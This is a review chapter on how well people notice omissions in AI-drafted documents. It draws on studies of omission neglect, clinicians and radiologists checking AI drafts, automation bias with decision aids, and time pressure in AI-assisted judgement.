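In 1969 and 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury published experiments in which pigeons learned when pecking a lighted key would bring food. For one group, a black dot appeared on the key in the trials that brought food. For the other group, it appeared in the trials that brought none, so its absence signaled food. Both groups could use the dot to tell the trials apart, but the pigeons learned clearly better when the dot meant food. Psychologists call this difference the feature-positive effect.

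Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) found the same effect in adult humans. Their participants had to work out from feedback which displays the experimenters counted as correct. They discovered the rule more easily when the correct displays had a particular feature than when the correct displays lacked it. The participants were intelligent and wanted to find the answer, so the difficulty isn't limited to pigeons or careless people.

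Suppose a manager reads an AI summary of every weekly meeting, and some of the summaries later cause trouble. If the bad ones all contained the phrase "as previously agreed", she might soon learn to be wary of it. She would probably take longer to notice that they all failed to say who was responsible for each task. The participants in these experiments also learned after each trial whether they were right, whereas a manager may never find out that a summary left something out.

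The effect has less bearing when the reader already knows what to look for. A teacher who remembers that the letter needs a consent form has no rule to discover. Even then, noticing that something is absent may take longer than noticing that something is present. People can find a circle with a line through it among plain circles in about the same time however many plain circles there are. When they look for the one plain circle among circles with lines, they take longer with every circle added, apparently because they have to check the circles one by one. This result shows that people can know exactly what is missing and still have to search for it, but it is at most an analogy for checking a document, since it concerns vision and reading is already slow and sequential.

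### Omission neglect in consumer judgement

Shoppers often judge a product from a short description whose contents someone else chose, which is similar to reading an AI summary. From the early 1990s, the psychologists David Sanbonmatsu and Frank Kardes and their colleagues ran experiments in which people read product descriptions that left out attributes a buyer would want to know about. People often formed strong opinions from very little information, and they were no more cautious when important attributes were missing. The researchers called this omission neglect.

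Their general account is that a missing attribute doesn't attract attention, so people base their opinion on the attributes in front of them and give those too much weight. People who do notice the gap may still adjust too little, especially if they have already formed an opinion. This fits the car diagram results well, since the students barely allowed for the missing branches and the mechanics allowed for them only in part.

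Comparison is one thing that helps people notice missing information. A buyer may be satisfied with a camera advertisement that praises the picture quality, light body and bright screen until she reads about a second camera whose description also gives the battery life. In the experiments, people judged a thin description more cautiously when they saw it beside a fuller one. Prior knowledge has a similar effect, because someone who knows cameras already knows what to ask about. Warnings and prompts to think about what matters before judging also have this effect.

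Omission neglect is strongest when people have nothing fuller to compare an answer with, which is usually the case when a model gives a user a single answer. If the teacher still has last year's trip letter, though, she can compare it with the new one, and the missing consent form should be much easier to see.

A buyer who rates a camera favourably may have noticed that the advertisement left out battery life and assumed it was about average, which is a reasonable guess for a modern camera, so the rating doesn't prove that she overlooked anything. Comparisons change people's ratings, which suggests that many had not thought about the missing attribute, but some could have thought about it and then changed their guess. The distinction matters for AI output. A doctor who sees no allergies in a note and assumes the patient has none may well have noticed the gap and drawn a bad inference from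 it, while one who never thinks about allergies has not noticed the gap.

### Readers with half the facts

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked people directly whether they had enough information. They recruited 1,261 Americans online, and each read an article about a school whose local water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain, and each choice had its own risks.

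The 252 people in the control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate, and one neutral point. Another 503 people read only the neutral point and the three arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral point and the three arguments for staying separate. Everyone then recommended what the school board should do. Half of the people who had read a one-sided article then answered questions about the information they had received. To test whether people would change their minds, the other half were given a second article containing the arguments they had missed.

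People with half the information and people with all of it both thought they had about as much as they needed. Their ratings of the information's adequacy, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.00 (95 percent confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022), so any real difference is likely to be tiny. They were also about equally sure of their competence to make the decision, averaging 0.80 and 0.81 in the one-sided groups and 0.81 in the control group.

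In the control group, 55 percent recommended merging. The regression estimates imply that about 88 percent of those who read only the arguments for merging recommended it, as did about 23 percent of those who read only the arguments against. Each group believed, on average, that most other people would agree with them.

The people with less information were slightly more confident in their recommendation, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.65 in the control group. Average confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67 among those who then read the missing arguments. Neuroscience News quotes Fletcher, one of the researchers, as saying that most people will accept a few pieces of information that seem "to line up". This explanation is plausible because the shorter articles contained no arguments against the favoured choice. But those articles were both shorter and more one-sided, so the experiment can't show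 which difference raised people's confidence. A summary that drops a few points at random from both sides might not have the same effect.

On average, participants rated their curiosity about reading a second article at 0.70 out of 1, and all the groups said they still had some questions. But they had no sense of how much was missing. When Gehlbach and colleagues asked whether they understood enough of the key details, those who had read half the arguments and those who had read all of them gave similar answers.

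That question also helps with a weakness in the main scale, which averaged ratings of the information's quantity, relevance, believability, importance and trustworthiness. A reader could reasonably find four points relevant and trustworthy while suspecting that others had been left out. The question about key details is closer to what the researchers wanted to know, and it gave much the same result.

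Gehlbach and colleagues expected people to stick to their first recommendation after reading the second article, but about a third changed it (36 percent of those who first read the case for merging and 32 percent of those who first read the case against). Their final recommendations were in line with the control group's. So most people were willing to use the missing information but hadn't realised they needed it before deciding.

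One objection is that participants could not have known what they were missing, since nothing in the article hinted at three more arguments. The researchers accept that some readers will therefore find the result trivial, but reply that people in ordinary life often can't tell what they are missing either. "Illusion" may be too strong a word for a reasonable judgement about the only article on offer. But the experiment shows that feeling you have enough information is poor evidence that you do. A user's satisfaction with an AI summary should therefore count as only weak evidence that the summary is complete.

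### Second findings on an X-ray

Radiologists have known for decades that a doctor who finds one abnormality on an image may miss another, which they call satisfaction of search. In experiments from 1990 on, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues had radiologists read the same chest X-rays with and without an artificial lung nodule added. The radiologists missed more of the real abnormalities when the nodule was there.

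The term "satisfaction of search" implies that radiologists miss further abnormalities because they find one, feel satisfied and stop looking. Eye-tracking studies suggest that this is at most part of the explanation, because radiologists often keep searching after the first finding and look directly at abnormalities they then fail to report. Some researchers now prefer the term "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause.

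The effect has also changed over time. When Berbaum and colleagues repeated the chest experiment with digital images, published in 2015, the added nodule no longer made radiologists worse at telling normal images from abnormal ones. It made them more reluctant to report anything else, so they made fewer correct reports and fewer false ones.

The missed abnormality in these studies is visible on the image, so it is more like a second false statement in an AI draft than an omission. The studies therefore offer only indirect support for the idea that people stop looking once a task seems complete. They didn't test cases like that of the teacher, who might correct the departure time in her letter, feel that she has now checked it, and send it without the consent form. The eye-tracking results also give reason to doubt that stopping early would fully explain such a mistake.

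### How well the findings apply to AI output

None of these experiments used AI output. How well a finding about a car diagram applies to a clinical note depends on what the reader already knows, and AI users often know more than the people in the experiments. The teacher wrote the list of ten requirements herself, whereas the readers in Gehlbach and colleagues' experiment had no way to find out about the other three arguments. The experiments therefore probably understate how well users notice a missed instruction. They apply better to a summary of a record that the user hasn't read, or to advice on a subject she doesn't know.

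The participants in these experiments estimated percentages, rated products or made recommendations. Nobody asked them to find what was missing from a draft. A reviewer with that instruction might do much better, as people do in the consumer experiments when something draws their attention to a gap. These studies therefore don't show how often people would notice omissions in AI drafts.

Many AI products carry a notice that the model can make mistakes. The car diagram experiment gives some reason to doubt that such a notice is enough, because its instructions included a more specific warning and the students still made little allowance for the missing branches. A general notice may also lead people to think of false statements before omissions. A warning that names the missing kind of content, such as medicines or test results, is much closer to the prompts that helped in the consumer experiments.

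The experiments support the claim that a coherent answer gives the reader no reason to look further. They don't establish the stronger claim that a polished answer makes people less careful, because the researchers never compared a polished description with a clumsy one that had the same gap. Gehlbach and colleagues' one-sided articles come closest, but they differed from the full article in length and balance rather than polish. To test the stronger claim, an experimenter would have to leave the same item out of a fluent draft and an awkward one, and see whether readers of the fluent draft missed it more often.

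The evidence also fits omission neglect somewhat better than the expectation of completion. Neither the car diagram nor the article about the school was described as complete, but people still made little allowance for what was missing. The experiments therefore don't test whether describing something as complete makes people miss more gaps.

The central results have held up reasonably well, though the replications vary in strength. The car diagram result has the best record, since its designers repeated it and later researchers found the same bias. Gehlbach and colleagues' published experiment replicated an earlier one of theirs with a larger and more diverse sample, but it used the same dilemma about two schools. They say the next step is to try other topics, including ones people already know about and have opinions on. A doctor reading a summary about her own patient would be a good example,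 because she might remember something the summary leaves out.

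## Experiments with gaps in AI drafts: how many do reviewers catch?

Researchers can test directly whether people notice omissions in AI drafts by giving them drafts with known gaps and counting how many gaps they fix. A gap that experimenters put in on purpose is a planted omission, and the share of real gaps that reviewers identify is their detection rate. In the study closest to everyday use, practising doctors had a detection rate of about 30 percent.

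### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Many American patients write to their doctor through an online portal, and some health systems now have a model draft the doctor's reply. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each edited AI draft replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the 18 drafts contained an error, and the researchers checked whether each physician's edits removed it.

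Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The first two are errors of commission, but the last two are best treated as omissions because neither draft included the urgent warning that the symptoms called for.

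At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and five caught the ketoacidosis error. One physician fixed all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply that contained an error.

Medical Economics gives an exact count only for the ketoacidosis draft, but the others can be closely estimated from the available figures. According to PcMED Project, the physicians missed the errors in 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts on average. Twenty physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts, so they missed about 53 errors in 80 reviews and caught about 27. Five of those catches were in the ketoacidosis draft, and no other draft can have had more than seven. The closest possible total is therefore 26, with seven catches in each of the other three drafts.

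| Error in the draft | Kind | Physicians who fixed it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled medicine | Commission | About 7 |
| Outdated vaccination advice | Commission | About 7 |
| Signs of a blood clot not recognised | Omission | About 7 |
| Ketoacidosis treated as a stomach virus | Omission | 5 |

Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. A colleague who saw their edits might reasonably have assumed that they had checked the whole reply.

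The study measured whether physicians fixed an error, not whether they noticed it. A physician who saw the misspelling but thought it harmless would count as having missed it. This is less of a problem for the omissions, because a doctor who recognised ketoacidosis in a child would be very unlikely to send advice about stomach viruses.

In a survey afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy, 75 percent said they were safe to use, and 70 percent said they were accurate. Nineteen of the 20 found them helpful, and they may well have been right, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But the same physicians had just sent most of the faulty replies, so their confidence is a poor measure of how well they had checked.

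Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. The physicians may have paid less attention because most of the drafts were fine. A plausible answer may have kept them from thinking of another diagnosis, and overworked doctors may welcome any tool that saves effort. The study didn't test these reasons, because every physician saw the same mix of drafts. No one wrote replies from scratch either, so we don't know how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis without a draft. Of the three causes proposed for the teacher's missing consent form, not knowing the subject seems the least likely here, since primary care physicians learn the signs of ketoacidosis in training.

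### Were the omissions harder to catch?

These physicians caught about 12 of 40 omissions (30 percent) and 14 of 40 false statements (35 percent). The difference is small, although people are often said to catch false statements more easily, and there is good reason to expect this because checking for each takes different work. Fox and colleagues measured a much larger difference in models, and they infer from the physicians' result that it is characteristic of machine reviewers rather than of reviewing in general.

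Four drafts are too few to support that inference. With 40 reviews of each kind, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from doctors catching omissions about 26 percentage points less often than false statements to catching them about 15 points more often. This interval is too narrow because it treats the reviews as independent, when the same 20 people made all of them and there were only two errors of each kind. If doctors really caught 35 percent of false statements and 25 percent of omissions, an experiment would need about 330 independent reviews of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

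The omissions and false statements also differed in other ways. Both omissions concerned emergencies, while one of the false statements was a spelling mistake. If doctors read more carefully when a patient may be in danger, omissions could be harder to catch in general even though the detection rates here were similar. Careful reading would not have been enough to catch the vaccination error, though, because a doctor also had to know the current guidance. The ketoacidosis draft was not purely an omission, since it also pointed to the wrong illness, and a doctor could have caught that by comparing the reply with the patient's message.

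The task probably made omissions easier to find than usual, because a portal message tends to be short and the physician has to read it anyway to answer it. Nobody in this study had to check a reply against a long record, so the similar rates don't contradict the argument about effort. They do show that a false statement in a short reply can still go unnoticed by most of the doctors who read it.

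A fairer comparison would start from one correct draft and make two faulty copies. One copy would omit the advice to go to hospital today, and the other would tell the patient to go next week. Each reviewer would see one copy, chosen at random, so that the importance of the advice and the length of the source would be the same for both kinds of error. The experiment would need many pairs, because one unusually obvious gap could otherwise decide the result.

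### Radiologists told to look for errors

Reviewers do better when finding errors is their whole task. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues tested twelve radiologists on 100 emergency reports from a hospital in Guangzhou, which were ordinary hospital reports rather than AI drafts. The researchers had planted 64 errors in half of the reports, including 12 omissions and 8 "insertions", meaning wrong words or phrases. The rest were spelling mistakes, confusions of left and right, and errors in details such as dates and units.

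Individual radiologists found between 42 and 92 percent of the omissions. Together they found 62 percent, almost exactly the same as for insertions:

| Readers | Omissions found | Insertions found |
|---|---|---|
| Four senior radiologists | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Four attending radiologists | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 19 of 32 (59.4%) |
| Four residents | 21 of 48 (43.8%) | 13 of 32 (40.6%) |
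| All twelve | 89 of 144 (61.8%) | 60 of 96 (62.5%) |

One resident caught 25 percent of the omissions according to the paper's abstract, but 5 of 12, or 42 percent, according to the detailed results. With the lower figure, the overall rate would fall only to 60 percent.

The detection rate for omissions wasn't unusual compared with the rates for other errors either. The radiologists found 73 percent of the left–right confusions, 65 percent of the spelling mistakes and 55 percent of the miscellaneous errors. The senior radiologists were better at catching insertions than omissions, but the test had only eight insertions, so one or two easy ones could explain the difference.

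The omissions in this study were unusually easy to check. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. Readers can spot many gaps by comparing these two sections of the same report. In one example from the hospital's own files, the findings describe thickened lining and fluid in the sinuses, but the impression reads "Normal study", which is false as well as incomplete. Shen and colleagues also counted dropped words as omissions, such as a missing "no" that turns "no fracture" into "fracture", though in AI output that would count as an error of commission.

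The radiologists didn't have the images, so if whoever wrote a report had overlooked a nodule and mentioned it nowhere, the radiologists couldn't have found out. The experiment therefore couldn't test the closest equivalent of a fact that an AI summary leaves out altogether.

So the 62 percent detection rate applies to people who were looking for errors in short documents, where the evidence of a gap was often on the same page. Half of the reports contained an error, which gave the readers good reason to stay alert. Errors are rarer in ordinary work. When the researchers ran a model over 800 unreviewed reports, two senior radiologists confirmed 117 of the errors it flagged, including 56 omissions. The researchers add that the radiologists they tested knew they were being observed and may have tried harder than usual. Those radiologists also took their time, averaging between 109 and 193 seconds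 per report, but still missed more than a third of the omissions.

How much reviewers catch depends heavily on the material. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (2026), junior radiologists found 80 percent of errors of all kinds and senior radiologists found 78 percent. The best of them caught 89 percent of the additions. Neither 30 nor 62 percent is a general figure for how many gaps people catch.

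### Physicians who edited discharge notes

In the portal experiment, the researchers chose the faulty drafts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) instead studied errors that a model made by itself. Their hospital in Seoul had built a note-writing tool by further training a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on medical text and real discharge cases. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases in a different order.

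An audit of the 50 drafts found six with an omission and one with invented content, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented passage, and the least experienced left it in. This detection rate of 83 percent is based on one error and six people, so the true rate for similar errors could plausibly be from about 44 to 97 percent.

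For the omissions, Song and colleagues checked the 36 notes that the physicians had written by hand for those six cases and found that 21 (58 percent) lacked the same item as the draft. They conclude that the missing details were of low salience and not critical to safety.

That is a reasonable reading, since an item that most experienced doctors leave out may not belong in the note. But it assumes that doctors usually write down what matters. Busy doctors also forget things, and six doctors in the same department may forget the same ones. The 58 percent also isn't a general omission rate for physicians, because the researchers only looked for items that the model had left out. Three other emergency physicians, who didn't know which notes were which, rated the handwritten notes as less complete overall than the drafts.

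In each of the other 15 handwritten notes, a physician had thought the item worth recording, and an hour later the same physician edited a draft that lacked it. If most of them put it back, that would suggest that people who know what belongs in a note can notice when it is missing. If most didn't, that would suggest the draft led them to drop something they had considered important that same day. The study doesn't report how many put it back, so it gives no detection rate for omissions. Without one, the deleted splint doesn't show that physicians catch inventions more often than gaps.

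The quality ratings give an indirect hint about what the editing did. The three physicians scored every note from 1 to 5:

| Note | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 4.03 | 4.11 |
| Model's draft | 4.34 | 3.98 |
| Draft after editing | 4.23 | 4.23 |

Editing made the drafts more concise and slightly less complete. The physicians seem to have mostly cut text, and their cuts seem to have lowered completeness more than their additions raised it. The drop in completeness may partly reflect the study design, though, because the raters saw each of the 50 drafts six times. In an analysis of only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts but no longer differed significantly in completeness.

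Most of the physicians stayed close to the draft. Their edited notes scored 0.83 against the draft on a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, and 0.69 against the notes they had written without it an hour earlier. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds without the draft to 32 with it, and the edited notes were rated better on every measure. But a physician who spends half a minute on a note is unlikely to check the record for things the draft left out.

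All of these experiments used clinical documents, and their rates may not carry over to contracts, program code or government letters, especially where the reviewer has nothing to compare the draft with.

### What a clean review is worth

When a reviewer reports nothing missing from a draft, how much that should raise confidence in its completeness depends on how often drafts are complete to begin with and how many gaps the reviewer usually catches.

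Suppose a school uses a model to draft 100 letters to parents. Seventy are complete and 30 have a gap. A colleague reviews them all and catches 30 percent of the gaps, about the rate for omissions in the portal experiment. She finds nine of the incomplete letters and passes the other 21 along with the 70 complete ones, so 77 percent of the 91 letters she passes are complete. Before her review the figure was 70 percent, so her approval raises the chance that a letter is complete by only seven percentage points.

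If she caught 90 percent of the gaps, she would find 27 of the incomplete letters and pass only three. Then 70 of the 73 letters she passed would be complete, or 96 percent. In general,

chance that a passed draft is complete = c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − d))

where c is the share of drafts that are complete before the review and d is the detection rate.

The next table applies the formula to three starting points. The first is the San Francisco audit, in which 53 percent of emergency summaries had no relevant omission. The second is the invented figure for the school letters. The third is the strict count by Fox and colleagues, in which 84.6 percent of scribe notes had none. The table uses detection rates of 30 percent (from the portal experiment), 62 percent (from the radiology experiment) and 90 percent (hypothetical).

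| Complete before review | Reviewer catches 30% | Reviewer catches 62% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 75% | 92% |
| 70% | 77% | 86% | 96% |
| 84.6% | 89% | 94% | 98% |

These combinations of detection and omission rates are only illustrations, since nobody measured both on the same documents. If the detection rate is 30 percent, an emergency summary that a reviewer has approved has more than a one in three chance of missing something relevant.

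The calculation also assumes that each incomplete draft has only one gap. If a letter lacks both the payment deadline and the consent form, the reviewer may add the deadline but still send the letter without the form. If two reviewers each caught 30 percent of the gaps independently, 83 percent of the letters they both passed would be complete. The real figure would probably be lower, because people tend to miss the same hard cases.

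The formula ignores false alarms, in which a reviewer reports a gap in a complete draft. A few make little difference. The radiologists raised false alarms on between 2 and 8 of the 100 reports. If the school's reviewer wrongly queried 10 percent of the complete letters, she would pass 63 complete letters and 21 incomplete ones, so 75 percent of the letters she passed would be complete instead of 77. Frequent false alarms are a bigger problem. A reviewer who queried 30 percent of the complete letters and 30 percent of the incomplete ones would pass 49 and 21, which is 70 percent complete, the same as before the review. Her detection rate would still be 30 percent, so an experiment's detection rates alone can't show whether its reviewers could tell complete drafts from incomplete ones.

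## Experiments on silent decision aids and time pressure

The portal experiment had no group of physicians working without drafts, but older experiments compare people who have an automated decision aid with people who don't. In these experiments, the aid monitors for problems alongside a person, and the researchers arrange for it to miss some. An aid is silent when it fails to signal a problem.

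### A simulated flight with a monitoring aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without a decision aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the task in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into a red zone. A gauge went back to normal after 10 seconds, so a student who didn't look in time missed the event.

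Half of the students had an on-screen aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, gave a wrong instruction 6 times and gave no message 6 times.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent. The students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. Both groups had the same gauges and map on the screen, so the events were equally visible to both. (One passage in the NASA report puts accuracy on these events at 65 percent with the aid, which would mean 35 percent missed, but the report's overall scores only add up with the 2.44.)

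| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The published abstract reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this was true only for the twelve events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid did better overall, giving about eleven more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. The 3 percent figure also makes performance look slightly better than it was, because any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event, even if it was the wrong button.

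Afterwards, these students estimated on average that the aid had announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. This counts against the idea that people miss things simply because they believe the machine has caught everything, though the students may have formed this estimate only towards the end. Students who missed more events were also more likely to say that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the monitoring (a correlation of 0.44). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) quotes Skitka's explanation that "People like to take short cuts".

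In a second experiment, Skitka tried several ways of making people more vigilant. The 144 students, working alone or in pairs, missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events (31 percent). Adding a second person made no significant difference, although that person also had a page of multiplication problems to do. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help either, nor did explaining that people tend to miss events when an aid is silent. The explanation did reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

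For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every message from the aid. The reminder had no effect on missed events, which is unsurprising because it did not appear when the aid gave no message about an event. An AI product that attaches a warning or a source link to each statement has the same limitation.

### Mammograms with no mark on the tumour

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied professionals who read breast-screening images, whereas the students were novices playing something close to a computer game. Software marked suspicious areas on a paper copy of each mammogram, while the reader examined the original film and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

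Twenty readers worked through 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, with the software's marks. Alberdi and colleagues had deliberately chosen many cancers on which the software failed. It had put no mark on nine of them, and on another eleven it had marked only the wrong places. The readers recalled 52 percent of the cancers. This was so low that the researchers suspected the cases might be too hard, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without the software.

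| Cases | Recalled with the software | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no mark | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| 18 healthy cases, no mark | 6% | 12% |

The difficulty of the cases only partly explains why readers missed the unmarked cancers. Six experienced readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded that six tumours were probably invisible on the films. When those six were excluded, readers recalled 33 percent of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54 percent without it.

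The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random because they only thought of the second study after seeing the results of the first. The group with the software also did 9 points worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. That gap could be due to chance, but if it reflects a real difference between the groups, the software accounts for only about 12 points of the 21-point gap on the visible unmarked cancers. However, 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, so the group with the software was probably not the weaker one.

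Readers with the software recalled about half as many unmarked cancers as readers without it, but also about half as many unmarked healthy women. They seem to have become more willing to call an unmarked case normal, much like the radiologists in the later chest X-ray experiment who reported less of everything. Alberdi and colleagues think that some readers searched unmarked films less thoroughly. They also have reason to believe that others saw an abnormality, noticed that the software hadn't marked it, and decided that it was harmless. Telling those readers to look harder would not have helped, because they had already seen the tumour.

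The readers' decision to trust an unmarked film was reasonable, given what they knew. They had all used the software in an earlier trial, where only one or two of the unmarked cases in each set of 60 were cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The software had become much worse at finding cancer, and nobody had told the readers. Ten of them filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

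In that earlier trial, with 50 readers and 180 cases, the software had no significant effect on average. An average can hide this kind of harm, because an aid may help people find the problems it flags but make them worse at finding the rest.

### From an unmarked tumour to a missing item

Suppose the teacher asks a model to flag problems in her 40 consent forms. Five are unsigned, and the model flags four of them. One of the 36 unflagged forms is also unsigned, but the model's output does not distinguish it from the other 35. If she has learned that the model is usually right, she has good reason not to open them all. Someone reading a mammogram that the decision aid left unmarked is in the same position.

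Now suppose the model gives her a list of names instead of flags, and the list has four names when it should have five. The list identifies the same four forms as the flags, so the missing name should have much the same effect as the missing flag. She may not open the fifth form at all, or she may glance at it, see a faint mark where the signature should be, and accept it because the child's name isn't on the list.

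A summary works in a similar way when the reader treats it as a guide to what matters in the record. A doctor who reads a summary and then skims the notes may pass over a kidney problem because the summary didn't mention it, or notice the problem and assume it has been resolved.

The comparison is weaker when the summary replaces the source. The students could see the gauges throughout, and Alberdi and colleagues asked their readers to study the films as they usually would. Many people who ask for a summary never open the record, so even a vigilant reader has nothing to check the summary against. The students also knew to look for a needle in a red zone, whereas someone checking a summary has to judge which facts are important. For both reasons, the experiments probably understate the problem.

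Other differences make the reader's job easier than the student's. Someone checking a written record has more than 10 seconds to look at it and doesn't have to steer with a joystick at the same time. The summary may also contain clues to what is missing, such as when it lists insulin but never mentions diabetes. Detection software should mark every suspicious area on a mammogram, but a summary should leave most things out, so a careful reader has less reason to conclude that whatever it doesn't mention isn't there. For these reasons, the 41 percent figure shouldn't be applied to AI summaries. But a summary, like other aids, can make people worse at finding the things it misses, even when the evidence is in front of them and they know the aid makes mistakes.

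### Why a hurried reader might skip the source

Time pressure could add to this, because a hurried reader can use a draft without going back to the source, and most omissions can be found only there.

In the earlier example of an 18-sentence summary and a 120-sentence record, the look-ups took 6 minutes and the judgements 40. Suppose the reader does the look-ups first and then works through the record until her time runs out. With T minutes, where T is between 6 and 46, she covers this share of the record:

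share covered = (T − 6) / 40

If the gaps are spread evenly and she recognises 60 percent of the ones she reaches, she finds 0.6 × (T − 6) / 40 of all the gaps.

| Time available | Summary statements looked up | Record sentences judged | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 minutes | 18 of 18 | 120 of 120 | 60% |
| 26 minutes | 18 of 18 | 60 of 120 | 30% |
| 6 minutes | 18 of 18 | 0 of 120 | 0% |
| 3 minutes | 9 of 18 | 0 of 120 | 0% |

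In practice, readers skim, and some read the record before the draft. An experiment on whether time pressure affects detection of omissions more than detection of false statements would need drafts with both kinds of error and two groups of readers given different amounts of time. The experiments below varied how much time people had, but measured how they responded to advice.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

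Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images without AI and then, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a real AI model and were often wrong. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown.

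An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the level that a common DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 cases (7 percent), a pathologist who had been correct alone switched to a wrong answer that agreed with wrong AI advice. The rate was the same with and without the countdown (19 of 280 cases each).

This apparent null result rests on small numbers. Even if we treat the cases as independent, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 4 percentage points in either direction, which is large relative to a rate of 7 percent. The 7 percent is also a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the chance of being misled by wrong advice was higher.

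Time pressure did seem to affect how far people moved towards the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured this with

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

where "own" is the estimate the person made alone. A pathologist who said 20 percent alone, saw an AI estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same data again with a regression. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the weight on the person's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

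These shifts may also come from inconsistency in the pathologists' own estimates. A pathologist who guesses 20 percent today might guess 30 in two weeks without any advice, and the formula counts that change as reliance. Hurried guesses are probably less consistent, which would raise the score under time pressure, lower the regression weight on the earlier estimate, and possibly raise the weight on the AI's. No pathologist repeated the task without the AI, so the study can't separate inconsistency from the AI's influence.

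Rosbach and colleagues also suggest that time pressure made the harmful switches worse, because the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But there were 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI gave an estimate for every image, so it was never silent. The experiment measured the effect of wrong advice, so it can't show whether hurried pathologists miss things that an AI leaves out.

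### Logic puzzles against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, ran two larger experiments with members of the public. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a set of written rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as how often participants gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior. They created time pressure with a timer that turned red after 60 seconds on each alien, though participants could carry on.

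In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. When the AI's recommendation appeared along with the question, overreliance was 51 percent without timers and 56 percent with them, not a significant difference. People who had worked with a timer tended to keep hurrying after it was gone, which may have hidden an effect of time pressure.

In the second experiment, 316 people each worked either with timers throughout or without any. With timers, overreliance rose from 41 to 59 percent when the recommendation always came with the question, and from 36 to 44 percent when people had to answer before seeing it. It fell from 50 to 44 percent in a third condition, which mixed these two formats with unaided questions. Swaroop and colleagues report that only the first increase was significant.

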